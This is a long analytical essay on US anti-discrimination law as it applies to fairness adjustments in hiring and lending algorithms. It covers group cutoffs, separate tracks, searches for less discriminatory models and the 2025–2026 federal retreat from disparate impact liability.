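In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) reached a similar conclusion about governments. They compared separate credit-score cutoffs for Black and white borrowers to the 20 points Michigan gave minority applicants in *Gratz*, and doubted that any of three common defenses would work.

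A government might argue that race is only one of many inputs, but Michigan lost even though it also considered grades, essays, residency and many other factors. The government might instead withhold race from the finished model. Ho and Xiang thought a court would view this more favorably, but that the model could still treat people differently by race in practice. A third option is to equalize results across groups defined by a substitute for race, such as types of names. They thought this carried less risk, but a court could decide that the substitute amounted to race.

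A court may apply strict scrutiny even if a developer tries to make a model look neutral. The government must then show that its method is narrowly tailored, which is difficult if, as Ho and Xiang argue, a method that hides race rarely gives the best available combination of accuracy and fairness. Separate cutoffs for each group often do better on both, as Lipton and colleagues found with university applications, but they are the method most like the points system in *Gratz*.

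### Repairing damage the institution caused

Ho and Xiang draw their solution from cases about government contracts. A city that wants to favor minority-owned firms must first show that these firms win a smaller share of its contracts than their share of qualified firms, and that the city played some part in causing the gap. If the evidence is strong enough, the city can use explicit numbers, for example by treating a minority-owned firm's bid as lower than it is. A federal appeals court struck down a Defense Department program of this kind in 2008 and found fault with the department's statistical studies, but Ho and Xiang stress that the court didn't reject price adjustments in principle.

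Suppose the city in the example wants the 120–80 split, which requires cutoffs of 73 for group A and 64 for group B. It finds that biased ratings by its own managers lowered group B's scores by three points on average. Under Ho and Xiang's argument, the city could defend adding back those three points, but not the other six points of the gap between the cutoffs. They see this limit as an advantage because computer scientists have little guidance on how large a correction should be, and the contracting cases tie the correction to the size of the harm.

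The city would need causal evidence to show how much of the gap in scores came from the managers and how much from schools or other employers. Ho and Xiang recommend methods that estimate what the scores would have been without a particular cause, but they acknowledge that existing fairness methods don't separate causes by who was responsible for them.

Knowing the cause can also change the remedy. In one of their examples, a technology company's model rewards applicants for taking elective computer science courses. Minority students took fewer of these courses because they felt alienated in them, so the number they took predicts little about their job performance. The company could give the courses less weight for minority applicants instead of lowering their cutoff. But the example shows how narrow this legal route is, because the company didn't run the courses and may not be allowed to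 remedy what happened in them.

Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that the route is too narrow to be much use. She points out that governments can rarely prove their own past discrimination and have little reason to collect evidence that could be used to sue them. Many racial gaps also come from ordinary mistakes in building a model, such as missing records or a badly chosen measure of success. A city that bought a model trained on another organization's records might see such a mistake and have no legal basis for correcting it. Ho and Xiang raised the same problem themselves and offered a partial answer, which is that the Supreme Court has suggested a government may act if it was a "passive participant" in a discriminatory market.

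### Why noticing race may not be discrimination

Kim's main argument is that the other scholars turn to affirmative action law too early. That law applies only after a challenger has shown disparate treatment or, in a constitutional case, a racial classification. Employers and governments often take race into account in ways that are neither. Texas, for example, guaranteed university places to the top tenth of each high school class because it wanted more minority students. The Supreme Court did not object to that guarantee when it reviewed the university's admissions in *Fisher v. University of Texas*.

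Kim also relies on *Duffy v. Wolle*, in which a man lost a promotion to a woman after his employer advertised the post nationally to attract diverse applicants. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that discrimination law does not recognize having to compete with more qualified people as a harm.

Kim then applies this reasoning to the stages of building a model. Suppose supervisors gave Black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues. A developer who drops the ratings makes it harder for some white applicants to get jobs, but they were never entitled to benefit from biased ratings. Another example is a model that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. Its designers had measured need by past spending, but Black patients receive less care than equally sick white patients. When researchers had the model predict chronic illness instead, it worked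 about as well and the racial gap shrank substantially.

The table applies Kim's conclusions to the hiring example.

| Change to the hiring model | Is it discrimination, in Kim's view? |
|---|---|
| Collect more records from group B | No |
| Drop managers' ratings after finding that they are biased | No |
| Predict a less biased measure of good work | No |
| Remove features or retrain automatically until the gap closes | Uncertain, with more risk if the totals are the only aim |
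| Let the model weigh other facts differently by race | Often not, unless it uses race mechanically to reach a number |
| Hire the top 20% of each group | Probably yes |

The deciding factor is often whether the developer has a reason for the change besides the totals. An employer can explain that it dropped employment gaps from the model because they don't predict performance. If it instead raised λ, the weight on the penalty, until the split reached 120–80, its only reason is the split. Kim's argument therefore protects a developer who repairs a model much more than one who trains it toward a target.

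Kim finds support in a footnote to *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke*, the 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a medical school's reserved places for minority students. Justice Lewis Powell suggested there that considering race only to correct established inaccuracies in predicting academic performance might not be a preference. For an employer, this argument depends on whether its records are accurate. If managers underrated group B, moving offers to B could make the model's predictions more accurate. But if the records are right, the adjusted model hires slightly fewer good workers, and the employer can't call the change a correction.

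### Is the unadjusted model a fair baseline?

Bent's proposed test treats the model produced with the constraint switched off as the one the employer would otherwise have used. Kim doubts that any such model exists. A developer must decide what counts as good work, which records to use and what kind of model to train, and different decisions can produce equally accurate models that select different people. Kim cites experiments in which removing one person from the training data often changed the result for someone else. If the unadjusted model is only one of many possibilities, applicants in group A have no obvious right to the ranking it gave them.

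This is a good answer to someone who says a particular job was hers, but it explains less about the pattern across the group. Suppose the employer trains 100 ordinary models that differ only by chance. Nearly all of them select about 150 people from group A for offers, though not the same 150. Sixty of the 100 models select one applicant in A who is close to the cutoff. After the employer adds the penalty and trains 100 more, only 35 select her. She can't prove that the employer would have hired her, but the penalty has reduced her chances.

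Kim replies, citing *Duffy*, that reduced chances aren't enough and that a race-aware model may help some white applicants while hurting others. The comparison with *Duffy* is imperfect. The man in that case faced more competitors, but the applicant in group A faces the same competitors under a formula the employer chose so that fewer people in A would succeed. Some people in A will do better under the penalty, but mainly because they resemble people in group B.

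The baseline may also matter less under Title VII than this debate suggests. An applicant can win by showing that race was a motivating factor in her rejection, even if she can't show that she would otherwise have been hired. If the employer proves that it would have rejected her anyway, it is still liable, but her remedies are limited. Kim's better argument is that a choice made while designing a model may be too remote from any one rejection to have motivated it. It is more convincing when the developer drops a biased rating than when it trains the model to make 30 fewer offers to A.

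The employer's history also matters, as the school's did in Alito's comparison in the TJ case. A rejected applicant has a clearer baseline if the employer used the 150–50 model before adding the penalty.

### Comparing individuals or groups

Some of the disagreement arises because the employer compares the selection rates of two groups, while the rejected applicant compares herself with someone who was hired. *Teal* held that Title VII protects individuals, so the groups' selection rates don't settle whether the employer discriminated against a particular applicant.

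Bent considered whether a constraint's constitutionality might depend on what it compares. A group constraint uses race only in aggregate, unlike the bonus for each minority applicant in *Gratz*. But Bent thought it was still the most vulnerable kind, because requiring equal selection rates looks like a quota.

Other constraints apply to individuals. One requires the model to give similar scores to people with similar relevant qualifications. Another, counterfactual fairness, requires that a person's score would have been the same if her race had been different. Race may also have affected her grades and test scores, so the developer can't test this by changing only the race listed in her file. It needs a theory of how these facts influence one another, which it uses to estimate the applicant's underlying ability and recalculate her grades and test scores as if she belonged to another race.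 It then checks whether the model's prediction changes.

Bent suggested that courts might regard counterfactual fairness as neutral, since it applies the same way whatever a person's race. But the result depends on whether the developer's causal theory is right, which the data can't fully confirm. An employer that used it also might not reach 120–80, because the model wouldn't correct any part of the gap that the theory attributed to causes unrelated to race, and that part could be large.

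### Using race to interpret other facts

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that the law restricts the use of race in algorithms less than many people assume. She accepts that separate cutoffs for each race would probably be disparate treatment, but defends separate tracks, in which a person's race determines which other facts the model counts and how heavily it weighs them.

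Hellman's main example is a model that courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Suppose unstable housing predicts new crimes by white defendants but not by Black defendants. A model that ignores race would raise the scores of Black defendants with unstable housing even though their housing doesn't predict new crimes. Using a separate track for each race would avoid this.

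Hellman gives two reasons why using a group-adjusted model isn't disparate treatment. First, race affects the result only indirectly, by determining how the model uses other information. Hellman compares this to the census, which records race and has large effects on public spending without raising constitutional problems. Second, the model relies on a generalization about evidence, namely what unstable housing indicates, and not about a race. Similarly, police who use a witness's description of a suspect consider race without assuming that people of that race commit more crime.

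Purves and Davis (2023), in *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, reject both reasons. They imagine a Black defendant and a white defendant with identical records, including two drug convictions. The model adds two points per conviction for white defendants but only one for Black defendants, because police target Black people for drug arrests. Everything else in their records adds six points, and ten points means high risk. The white defendant scores ten and the Black defendant eight, so race alone explains why only one of them is high risk. Purves and Davis find it hard to imagine a more direct effect of race. They add that the developer could get identical scores by applying the racial adjustment at the end, so it can't matter morally that race enters the calculation early.

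They also argue that separate tracks do depend on generalizations about race. To use housing to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, the model has to rely on something like "Black people with unstable housing reoffend at this rate", which is a claim about members of a racial group.

The older cases that Ho and Xiang discuss partly support Purves and Davis, because they show that accuracy alone doesn't justify a classification. In *Craig v. Boren*, the Supreme Court struck down a higher drinking age for men, although police had arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving and only 0.18% of young women. The Court later held that a pension plan couldn't charge women more, although women lived about five years longer on average. Hellman could answer that those rules relied on claims about men or women as a whole, while separate tracks use group membership to interpret some other fact.

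That answer may not help an employer. Bent imagines a city where a written exam predicts success well for white firefighters and a field exam predicts it well for nonwhite firefighters. The city counts the written exam for 75% of a white candidate's score and 25% of everyone else's. Bent says this two-track model would violate Title VII's ban on adjusting test results by race, whatever the city's reasons. The same ban would apply to a hiring model with separate tracks unless a court decided that the model wasn't a test.

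### Who loses under tracks and cutoffs

Purves and Davis think separate tracks differ morally from separate cutoffs. If the cutoff is more lenient for Black defendants, every white defendant has reason to prefer it, whatever is in his record. With separate tracks, some white defendants would do better on the other track and some would do worse. If the tracks make the model more accurate, innocent people in both groups may face a lower average risk of a wrong result. Purves and Davis suggest that this benefit could help separate tracks survive strict scrutiny even if they are disparate treatment.

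They don't conclude that separate cutoffs are always wrong. A court that relaxes the cutoff for Black defendants can leave the cutoff for white defendants unchanged, so no white defendant is worse off. This defense doesn't apply to the hiring example, where lowering the cutoff for B means raising the one for A. Kim similarly argues that the phrase "affirmative action" fits criminal justice poorly because defendants aren't competing for a limited number of prison places.

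Separate tracks could still benefit qualified people in both groups when the number of jobs is fixed. Suppose an employer learns that employment gaps predict poor work only in group A and builds a track for each group. It still makes 150 offers to A and 50 to B, but the number going to qualified people rises from 120 to 126 in A and from 40 to 44 in B. This isn't racial balancing, because each group gets as many offers as before. But a woman in A who loses an offer because of a gap that wouldn't count against her in B has a straightforward complaint of disparate treatment.

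A more accurate model wouldn't produce a 120–80 split either, since even a perfect one would result in about 150 offers to A. Hellman's argument supports using race to make better predictions, but it supports a target of equal selection rates only if the employer's records are wrong about who does good work.

Hellman's own measure of possible unfairness leads to a similar result. She compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. Here a false positive is an offer to a weak candidate, and a false negative is a failure to make an offer to a good one.

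| | Weak candidates with offers (A, B) | Good candidates without offers (A, B) | Ratio (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted model | 30, 10 | 120, 40 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Equal selection rates | 21, 25 | 141, 25 | 0.15, 1.00 |

The ratios are equal in the unadjusted model and far apart in the adjusted one. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as proof of it. If the records are accurate, the measure gives more reason to investigate the adjusted 120–80 model than the unadjusted one.

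### Can purpose make a neutral model unlawful?

All these scholars have to explain how the developer's purpose matters. Kim agrees that purpose can make a neutral-looking model illegal. A developer who used racial data to find proxies for Black applicants and trained a model to exclude people with those proxies would be discriminating, even if the finished model never received data on anyone's race. A training penalty can use the same technique to select more Black applicants, so Kim needs a reason to treat it differently.

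The law professor Samuel Bagenstos, whom both Kim and Bent discuss, offers one possible reason. He argues that the Supreme Court applies strict scrutiny to every racial classification, but not to every neutral action with a racial goal. As Bent describes this view, a neutral action needs strict scrutiny only if the government meant to harm a racial group, and trying to close a gap does not count as intent to harm. Hellman takes up the same puzzle in a later article, *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, which argues that equal protection contains two separate commitments, one against treating people differently by race and one against intending to harm them.

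On this reading, a city could choose a neutral rule to increase B's offers, provided it didn't want to hurt A. But *Feeney* doesn't settle whether wanting to help B differs from wanting to hurt A when the number of offers is fixed. After *Ricci*, a good motive also looks like a weak defense, at least under Title VII.

Bent mentions another reading of *Ricci*, in which New Haven's decision counted as racial only because the city already had the results and particular firefighters could see what they had lost. This reading favors the developer because a training penalty doesn't itself show who lost out, although Bent's own test of switching off the constraint would let those people find out. It would also be a strange rule, since the same loss could be lawful or unlawful depending on whether the people affected could discover it.

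Bent also proposed pursuing racial goals without using race. A developer could require a model's predictions to stay the same when an applicant's address changes from a poor, mostly minority neighborhood to a wealthy, mostly white one. In the hiring example, this would help people in A who live in poor neighborhoods and do little for people in B who live in wealthy ones. The city could defend the requirement as a way to stop penalizing poverty, which is a better explanation than wanting 80 offers for B. But Ho and Xiang's warning about substitutes for race still applies, and the city's emails might show that it chose neighborhoods only because they correlate with race.

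### What later decisions did to these arguments

*SFFA* weakened Bent's constitutional argument the most. Bent had compared fairness constraints to the law school admissions program that the Supreme Court upheld in 2003, since both treat race as one factor among many. Ho and Xiang already doubted that comparison in 2020, and after *SFFA* it offers a city little protection. Bent also suggested that a city might have a strong enough interest in preventing its own future disparities. That suggestion relied partly on EEOC guidelines that the commission rescinded in 2026, and *Callais* didn't include such an interest among those the Court had recognized. Bent's argument for private employers has held up better because *Weber* and *Johnson* are still good law.

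Ho and Xiang had advised governments to justify such measures as remedies for past discrimination instead of as ways to promote diversity, and *SFFA* made that advice look prudent. *Callais* still accepts the remedial justification but requires specific instances of illegal discrimination. A study that finds a gap without showing who caused it would probably not be enough. The city in the example would have to prove both that its managers discriminated illegally and that their ratings lowered B's scores by three points.

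Kim wrote while *SFFA* was pending and expected the Court to limit its ruling to higher education. The decision didn't declare every awareness of race unlawful, so Kim's central distinction survived. But the Court reasoned that when places are limited, a preference for some applicants counts against others, which makes it harder to argue that nobody in A loses anything. Banks and colleagues now think courts could object even to reweighting the training data, whereas Kim treats the similar technique of oversampling a minority group as a repair that needs no justification.

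In a later article, *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Kim and Manish Raghavan argue that the four-fifths rule isn't a legal rule for establishing discrimination and is only a crude guide to which practices need a closer look. An employer that raised λ until its selection ratio reached 0.8 would therefore still need evidence of what was wrong with the original model.

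## May a developer pick the less disparate of two similarly accurate models?

An employer can narrow a gap between groups by training several ordinary models and deploying the one with the smallest gap among those that predict about equally well. This doesn't require relabelling data, adding a penalty or setting separate cutoffs. Lawyers and computer scientists use the term "less discriminatory algorithm" for a model that serves the same purpose about as well as another but has a smaller gap between groups. The employer still looks at group results to pick the model, though this looks like the mildest intervention available because nobody alters a score and the model never receives the trait.

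### Why equally accurate models can have different gaps

An imperfect model can usually spread its mistakes in many ways without making more of them, as Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. Suppose a model misses some good candidates in both groups. If another model rejects 60 good candidates from group A that the first selected, but selects 60 good candidates from group B that the first missed, it is just as accurate and its gap is smaller. A developer can't make these swaps deliberately, because nobody knows in advance who will do the job well. But small changes in training, such as a different random starting point, a different sample of records or another way of filling in missing data, produce them by chance.

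Suppose the employer trains two new models and tests both on 10,000 past records, 6,000 from group A and 4,000 from group B. As before, 40% of A and 20% of B did the job well, and each model picks a fifth of the people.

| | Accuracy | Offers to A | Offers to B | Selection ratio | Offers to good candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate model | 84.0% | 1,500 (25%) | 500 (12.5%) | 0.50 | 1,800 |
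| Less disparate model | 83.7% | 1,440 (24%) | 560 (14%) | 0.58 | 1,785 |

Accuracy here is the share of people the model classifies correctly, whether by picking a good candidate or passing over a weak one. In a round of 200 offers, using the less disparate model would move six offers from A to B, and the employer would make one or two fewer good hires.

### How much a search can find

An employer might say that its gap is the unavoidable price of accuracy. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when that is true. They measured a model's usefulness as:

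utility = share of good candidates selected − c × share of weak candidates selected

Here c sets how much a bad hire matters compared with a missed good one. They proved that some rule with no gap and at least the same utility exists whenever the original model's utility is no higher than:

1 − (40% − 20%) × the smaller of (people in A ÷ good candidates) and (c × people in B ÷ weak candidates)

The percentages are the two groups' base rates. When c is 1, the limit in the example is 0.88, and the 84.0% model's utility is only 0.53. The employer therefore can't claim that the gap is mathematically unavoidable. However, the proof assumes a person who already knows how everyone would perform and can hire as many people as needed. It doesn't show that a developer could build such a model from real applications.

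Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Under the same generous assumptions, though, a firm can efficiently find a model as close to the least discriminatory one as it likes.

Their experiments give a better idea of what a simple search achieves. They trained 10,000 models for each setup on two public datasets, one about personal income and one about German borrowers. They repeatedly sampled up to 100 models, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of records and checked it on another. On the income data, the chosen model's gap was 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average for the sampled models. Decision trees had the largest reduction, with no statistically clear loss of utility. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, gained a little utility,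 while logistic regression lost some. On the German data, which are much smaller and had little gap to begin with, the search made no reliable difference.

The 84.0% model has a 12.5-point gap in selection rates, so even a 4.5-point reduction would leave the rates far from equal. An employer that insists on a 120–80 split will probably need a stronger method than random retraining.

A search could also go on forever, which lenders have complained about. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a rule for stopping, based on this quantity:

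expected gain from one more model = chance that it beats the best so far × average improvement if it does

The method gives an upper bound on the expected gain from training another model, without assuming much about future models. After 100 models, for example, the developer can be 95% confident that the next has at most a 7.4% chance of beating the smallest gap so far. If that gap is 10 points, the next model can reduce it by at most 10 points, so the expected gain is at most 0.74 points. The developer stops when the bound falls below the gain that would justify training another model, and can show a court the calculation.

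In tests on income, employment and mortgage data, each new model after about the 60th gained only hundredths of a percent. But the guarantee covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, so a plaintiff could still argue that the employer should have collected better data or predicted something else.

### Why a smaller gap may not last

When a developer picks the model with the smallest gap out of 100, that gap is probably small partly by chance in the test records, and it tends to widen on new applicants. In Laufer and colleagues' experiments, the decision tree with the smallest gap on the first set of records also had the smallest gap on the second set in 73% of trials. For random forests the figure was 30 to 37%, and on the German data it was below 2%.

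The problem is worse in court, because both sides have already seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme example of a rule that picks exactly the good candidates in the employer's old records and everyone in the new applicant pool. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and shows no gap between groups in the new pool, but it is useless for hiring. A flexible enough model can do something similar less obviously. The employer also can't check an alternative model's accuracy on recent applicants it rejected, because it never saw them work.

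Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its projected performance. A court would ask whether the alternative could reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate on future applicants and to produce a significantly smaller gap among them. Laufer and colleagues would generally judge the employer's past conduct by the data it had before launch. If two models looked the same in that data, a gap that appeared later doesn't show that the employer chose badly, although it may be a good reason to switch.

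### What "equally effective" decides

Title VII doesn't specify whether 83.7% accuracy is close enough to 84.0% for the model to count as an alternative. It only refers courts to the law as it stood before *Wards Cove*, and Black, Koepke and colleagues describe that law as unclear. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust* (1988), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that an alternative must be equally effective and that its cost matters, but a majority adopted her view only in *Wards Cove*, which Congress overturned.

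Lower courts have since asked for alternatives that are "equally effective" or "equally valid", while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective". The federal housing department rejected the "equally effective" standard for housing cases in 2013, but the Justice Department now demands it.

| How a court might read the standard | Does the 83.7% model qualify? |
|---|---|
| At least as accurate on the test records | No |
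| No less accurate than chance could explain | Yes with 10,000 records, no with 100,000 |
| Within one or two percent | Yes |

The second row assumes that the models disagree about 7% of people. With 10,000 records, that is 700 people, of whom the more accurate model gets 365 right and the other 335. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. With 100,000 records and the same percentages, chance would almost never produce one. An employer with more data could therefore defeat an alternative that an employer with less data might have to accept. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the alternative must be at least as accurate for each group separately. The 83.7% model can't meet it, because a model that is less accurate overall must be less accurate for at least one group.

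Lenders have argued about such margins for years. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Most lenders searched for less disparate models by removing one input at a time and retraining, but a few built thousands of candidates and accepted a performance loss of 1 or 2%. Other modeling teams refused almost any loss. One specialist complained that the same firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5% before retraining it. A plaintiff could use that inconsistency, because an employer that tolerates a two-point decline for convenience can't easily argue that avoiding a 0.3-point loss is a business necessity.

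### Is choosing by group results disparate treatment?

Title VII provides the best argument for choosing the less disparate model. Congress made employers liable for refusing a suitable alternative with a smaller impact, and an employer can't identify one without comparing group results. If that comparison were illegal, employers couldn't legally comply with this part of the statute. Kennedy's passage in *Ricci* on designing a fair test also supports the choice, if the employer compares the models on past records before it scores any applicants.

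The argument against this is that the group totals are the only reason to choose one equally accurate model over the other. Seattle also used race only to break ties between students, and it lost. The employer can answer that Seattle looked at each student's race, while the employer looked only at totals, before anyone applied. A rejected applicant in group A can reply, citing *Feeney*, that the employer chose the model because it would select fewer members of her group.

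The employer's defense also depends on whether the 83.7% model counts as "equally effective." If it does, keeping the 84.0% model might expose the employer to disparate impact liability, and *Ricci* requires evidence of that risk for race-based action. If it doesn't, an employer that switches has given up accuracy for group totals and lacks that defense. Banks and colleagues warned that courts could find this kind of switch discriminatory. A city is in a weaker position in either case, because a statute can't authorize a choice that the Constitution forbids.

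The number of models may also matter. Choosing between two finished models resembles choosing between two exams, but picking the least disparate of 10,000 is closer to training toward a target, even if no single model was trained with a penalty for disparity. One lender in Black, Bogen and colleagues' interviews lets developers check the gap between groups with an automated tool but limits how often they can use it. Its lawyer worried that someone could run 150 versions and get at the demographic information in a "backhanded way".

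### Comparing proxies instead of totals

In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) offers a different basis for choosing. *SFFA* gave no test for when a neutral variable becomes a forbidden substitute for race. Fagan would compare models by their proxy power, which is how much race indirectly explains their results. In one hypothetical, two lending models each predict repayment with 95% accuracy. One uses credit score, income and age, and race explains 8% of the variation in repayment. The other uses data such as the applicant's device type and email provider, and race explains 5%. Fagan would require the lender to use the second.

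An employer that followed this approach could say that it was reducing the influence of race rather than seeking more offers for group B, a position that is easier to defend after *SFFA*. Fagan suggests that courts might develop a standard of "practical equivalence" for small differences in accuracy. The 83.7% model might meet that standard, but it would also need to have the lower proxy power, and its selection ratio alone doesn't establish that it does.

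But proxy power is hard to measure. One of Fagan's methods is to add race to a model and check how much the predictions improve, with a smaller improvement indicating less proxy power. This can give the wrong answer when the proxies are very good. Fagan describes a bank whose model uses changes of surname and the number of joint accounts, which together reveal perfectly who is divorced. Adding marital status to that model wouldn't improve its predictions, so the method would score the pair as having no proxy power. Fagan does warn that the measure needs careful analysis.

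### Who should look for the alternative?

Black, Koepke and colleagues want employers, lenders and landlords to search for less disparate models before they deploy one. They argue that a model can't be "necessary" if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller gap between groups. Developers already compare many versions for accuracy, so comparing group results too adds little work. A rejected applicant doesn't have the data or computers to do this search.

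They also find some support in older law. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* that a company had to show there was no acceptable alternative. In 1975 the Supreme Court left it to the plaintiff to show that an alternative existed, as Title VII now does, but some courts have still considered alternatives when deciding whether an employer proved necessity.

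Fagan would leave the burden on plaintiffs. A company that profits from its current model has a reason to stop searching early, and a court would have to study the code and data to decide whether it had searched enough. Fagan prefers a competition in which each side builds a model and a court compares them on data that neither side has seen. This would largely solve the problem of judging models on familiar data, but it only works if plaintiffs can get suitable data and pay experts. Fagan suggests class actions and philanthropy to cover the cost.

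Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, try to make the plaintiff's task cheaper. Their method estimates the lowest prediction loss that a large model could achieve at each size of gap, using only small models:

lowest loss at a given gap = part that depends on model size and amount of data + part that depends on the gap

A plaintiff trains small models (in principle, seven are enough) with different penalties on the gap between groups, fits a formula with seven constants to the results, and enters the size of the employer's model. If that model has a much larger gap than the formula predicts for its loss, a better alternative probably exists. The plaintiff doesn't need the employer's model itself, only test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data it was trained on.

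Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 artificial records with 20 features each, using 100 penalty weights and three runs for each weight. As the models grew, the predicted curves followed the measured ones closely but not perfectly. The tests didn't vary the amount of data, and several sets of constants fitted about equally well. The method still needs a test on real hiring or lending records.

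The curve also has two legal weaknesses. First, courts want an actual alternative, and Cen and colleagues acknowledge that a curve might only help a plaintiff obtain more evidence. Second, the curve comes from models trained with a penalty on the group gap. If *Ricci* or *Callais* prevents the employer from using such a penalty, the curve may point to an alternative that the employer can't lawfully adopt.

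### Does measuring a gap create a legal risk?

Measuring a gap between groups isn't disparate treatment by itself because it doesn't change anyone's result, and Justice Kennedy's opinion in the Seattle case allowed it. The risk is that the measurements might later be used as evidence against the developer.

If an employer finds the 83.7% model and keeps the 84.0% one, a plaintiff may be able to use the alternative in the employer's files instead of having to build one. Black, Koepke and colleagues think a court should be able to treat this as evidence that the employer refused a better option. Laufer and colleagues object to punishing a firm merely for rejecting a model that later turns out to be less disparate, since even an honest search will often reject such a model. An employer can partly protect itself by recording why it rejected each model and what it knew at the time.

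Measurement can also support a claim of intentional discrimination. Fagan argues that once a university knows that an applicant's high school almost perfectly reveals her race, continuing to use it looks deliberate if grades and test scores would work just as well. Under *Feeney*, knowing about a gap doesn't by itself prove intent, so a report showing one isn't enough. The argument is strongest when the variable adds nothing to accuracy, because the institution then has no other explanation for keeping it.

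Many lenders respond by separating the people who build models from those who test them. Only the testers see data on race. At some firms the builders can't see the test results, so they know they must change a model but not what is wrong with it. This separation makes it harder to accuse the builders of using race, but several people told Black, Bogen and colleagues that it makes complex models very difficult to fix.

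Not measuring is also risky, because a plaintiff can calculate selection rates from the employer's decisions, and not knowing about a disparity is no defense to a disparate impact claim. One lawyer in the interviews said that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's risk, and another said that their institution wouldn't review its models at all without the legal risk. The consumer bureau therefore weakened lenders' main reason to look for disparities when it removed the effects test from its credit regulation, although Black, Bogen and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the credit statute itself to forbid disparate impact.

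## Can a government require developers to reduce group disparities?

A law that makes employers liable for gaps between groups gives them a reason to close the gaps, and one way to do that is to treat people differently by race. The Constitution almost never allows a government to treat people differently by race itself, but the Supreme Court has never decided how far a government may go in pressuring others to do so. In 2026 the Justice Department raised this question twice, against the EEOC's reading of Title VII and against a Colorado law on AI.

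### Scalia's warning and Kennedy's limits

Justice Scalia joined the majority in *Ricci* but wrote separately that the Court had only postponed "the evil day" when it would have to decide whether Title VII's disparate impact rules are constitutional. He reasoned that if the federal government may not discriminate by race, it may not pass laws that make employers do so either. In his view, disparate impact liability puts "a racial thumb on the scales" because it requires employers to look at the racial results of their policies and base decisions on them.

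In the 1,000-applicant example, an employer that learns its selection ratio is 0.5 can satisfy the four-fifths rule by moving 20 offers from group A to group B. It might do so even if its model is entirely job-related, since changing 20 hires may cost less than a lawsuit.

Scalia considered one defense of the law, that courts could treat a disparity as evidence that helps to "smoke out" employers who hide intentional discrimination. But he thought Title VII arguably reached too far for that defense, because an employer that acted in good faith can still lose.

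Justice Kennedy addressed the same worry in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas nonprofit accused a Texas agency of approving too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city neighborhoods and too few in mostly white suburbs. The Court held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. Kennedy's majority opinion also set limits, because he thought defendants might otherwise adopt racial quotas to protect themselves:

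- A statistical gap is not enough. The plaintiff must show that a particular policy of the defendant caused it.
- Defendants must have room to explain what valid interest the policy serves.
- Courts should strike down only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", and should prefer race-neutral remedies.

The nonprofit later lost in the trial court because it had not proved causation. Kennedy also wrote that housing authorities may pursue diversity with race-neutral tools, and that being aware of race when they do so is not unconstitutional. He had said something similar about schools in the Seattle case, in an opinion no other justice joined. Four justices joined him this time, although only two of them, Sotomayor and Kagan, are still on the Court.

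### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority. It also directed the attorney general to start repealing the Title VI effects rules and to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose such liability.

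The Justice Department repealed its Title VI disparate-impact rules on December 10, 2025. It argued that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination and gives agencies no power to go further. The Supreme Court had cast doubt on the rules in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), which held that private individuals couldn't sue to enforce them.

Title VII was harder to change because Congress wrote its disparate impact test into the statute. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether that test was constitutional as the commission had been applying it. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered on June 9 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concluded that the EEOC's reading of the statute was unconstitutional, though it didn't declare the statute itself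 invalid. Under that reading, an employer could be liable for effects alone, however unlikely it was that the employer meant to discriminate.

### The premise of the June opinion

The office's argument starts from the settled rules that equal protection guarantees equal treatment, not equal results, and that a government may not compel or encourage private parties to discriminate by race. The office then argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so nearly every employer is exposed to a lawsuit, and many will protect themselves by managing the racial makeup of their workforces. Its main example is *Ricci*, in which New Haven threw out its exams even though it had no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate impact case. The office takes this as proof that the threat of a lawsuit affects employers' decisions even where liability is unlikely.

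The office maintains that a race-neutral action is still intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, because members of one group lose out. On that view, a training penalty that moves the split from 150–50 to 120–80 is disparate treatment of group A, even if the finished model never receives anyone's race.

The office cites *Callais* and Justice Alito's dissent in the Thomas Jefferson case for this point, but neither settles it. In *Callais*, Louisiana had openly sorted voters by race to reach its goal. Only one other justice joined Alito's dissent, which was from the Court's decision not to hear the case.

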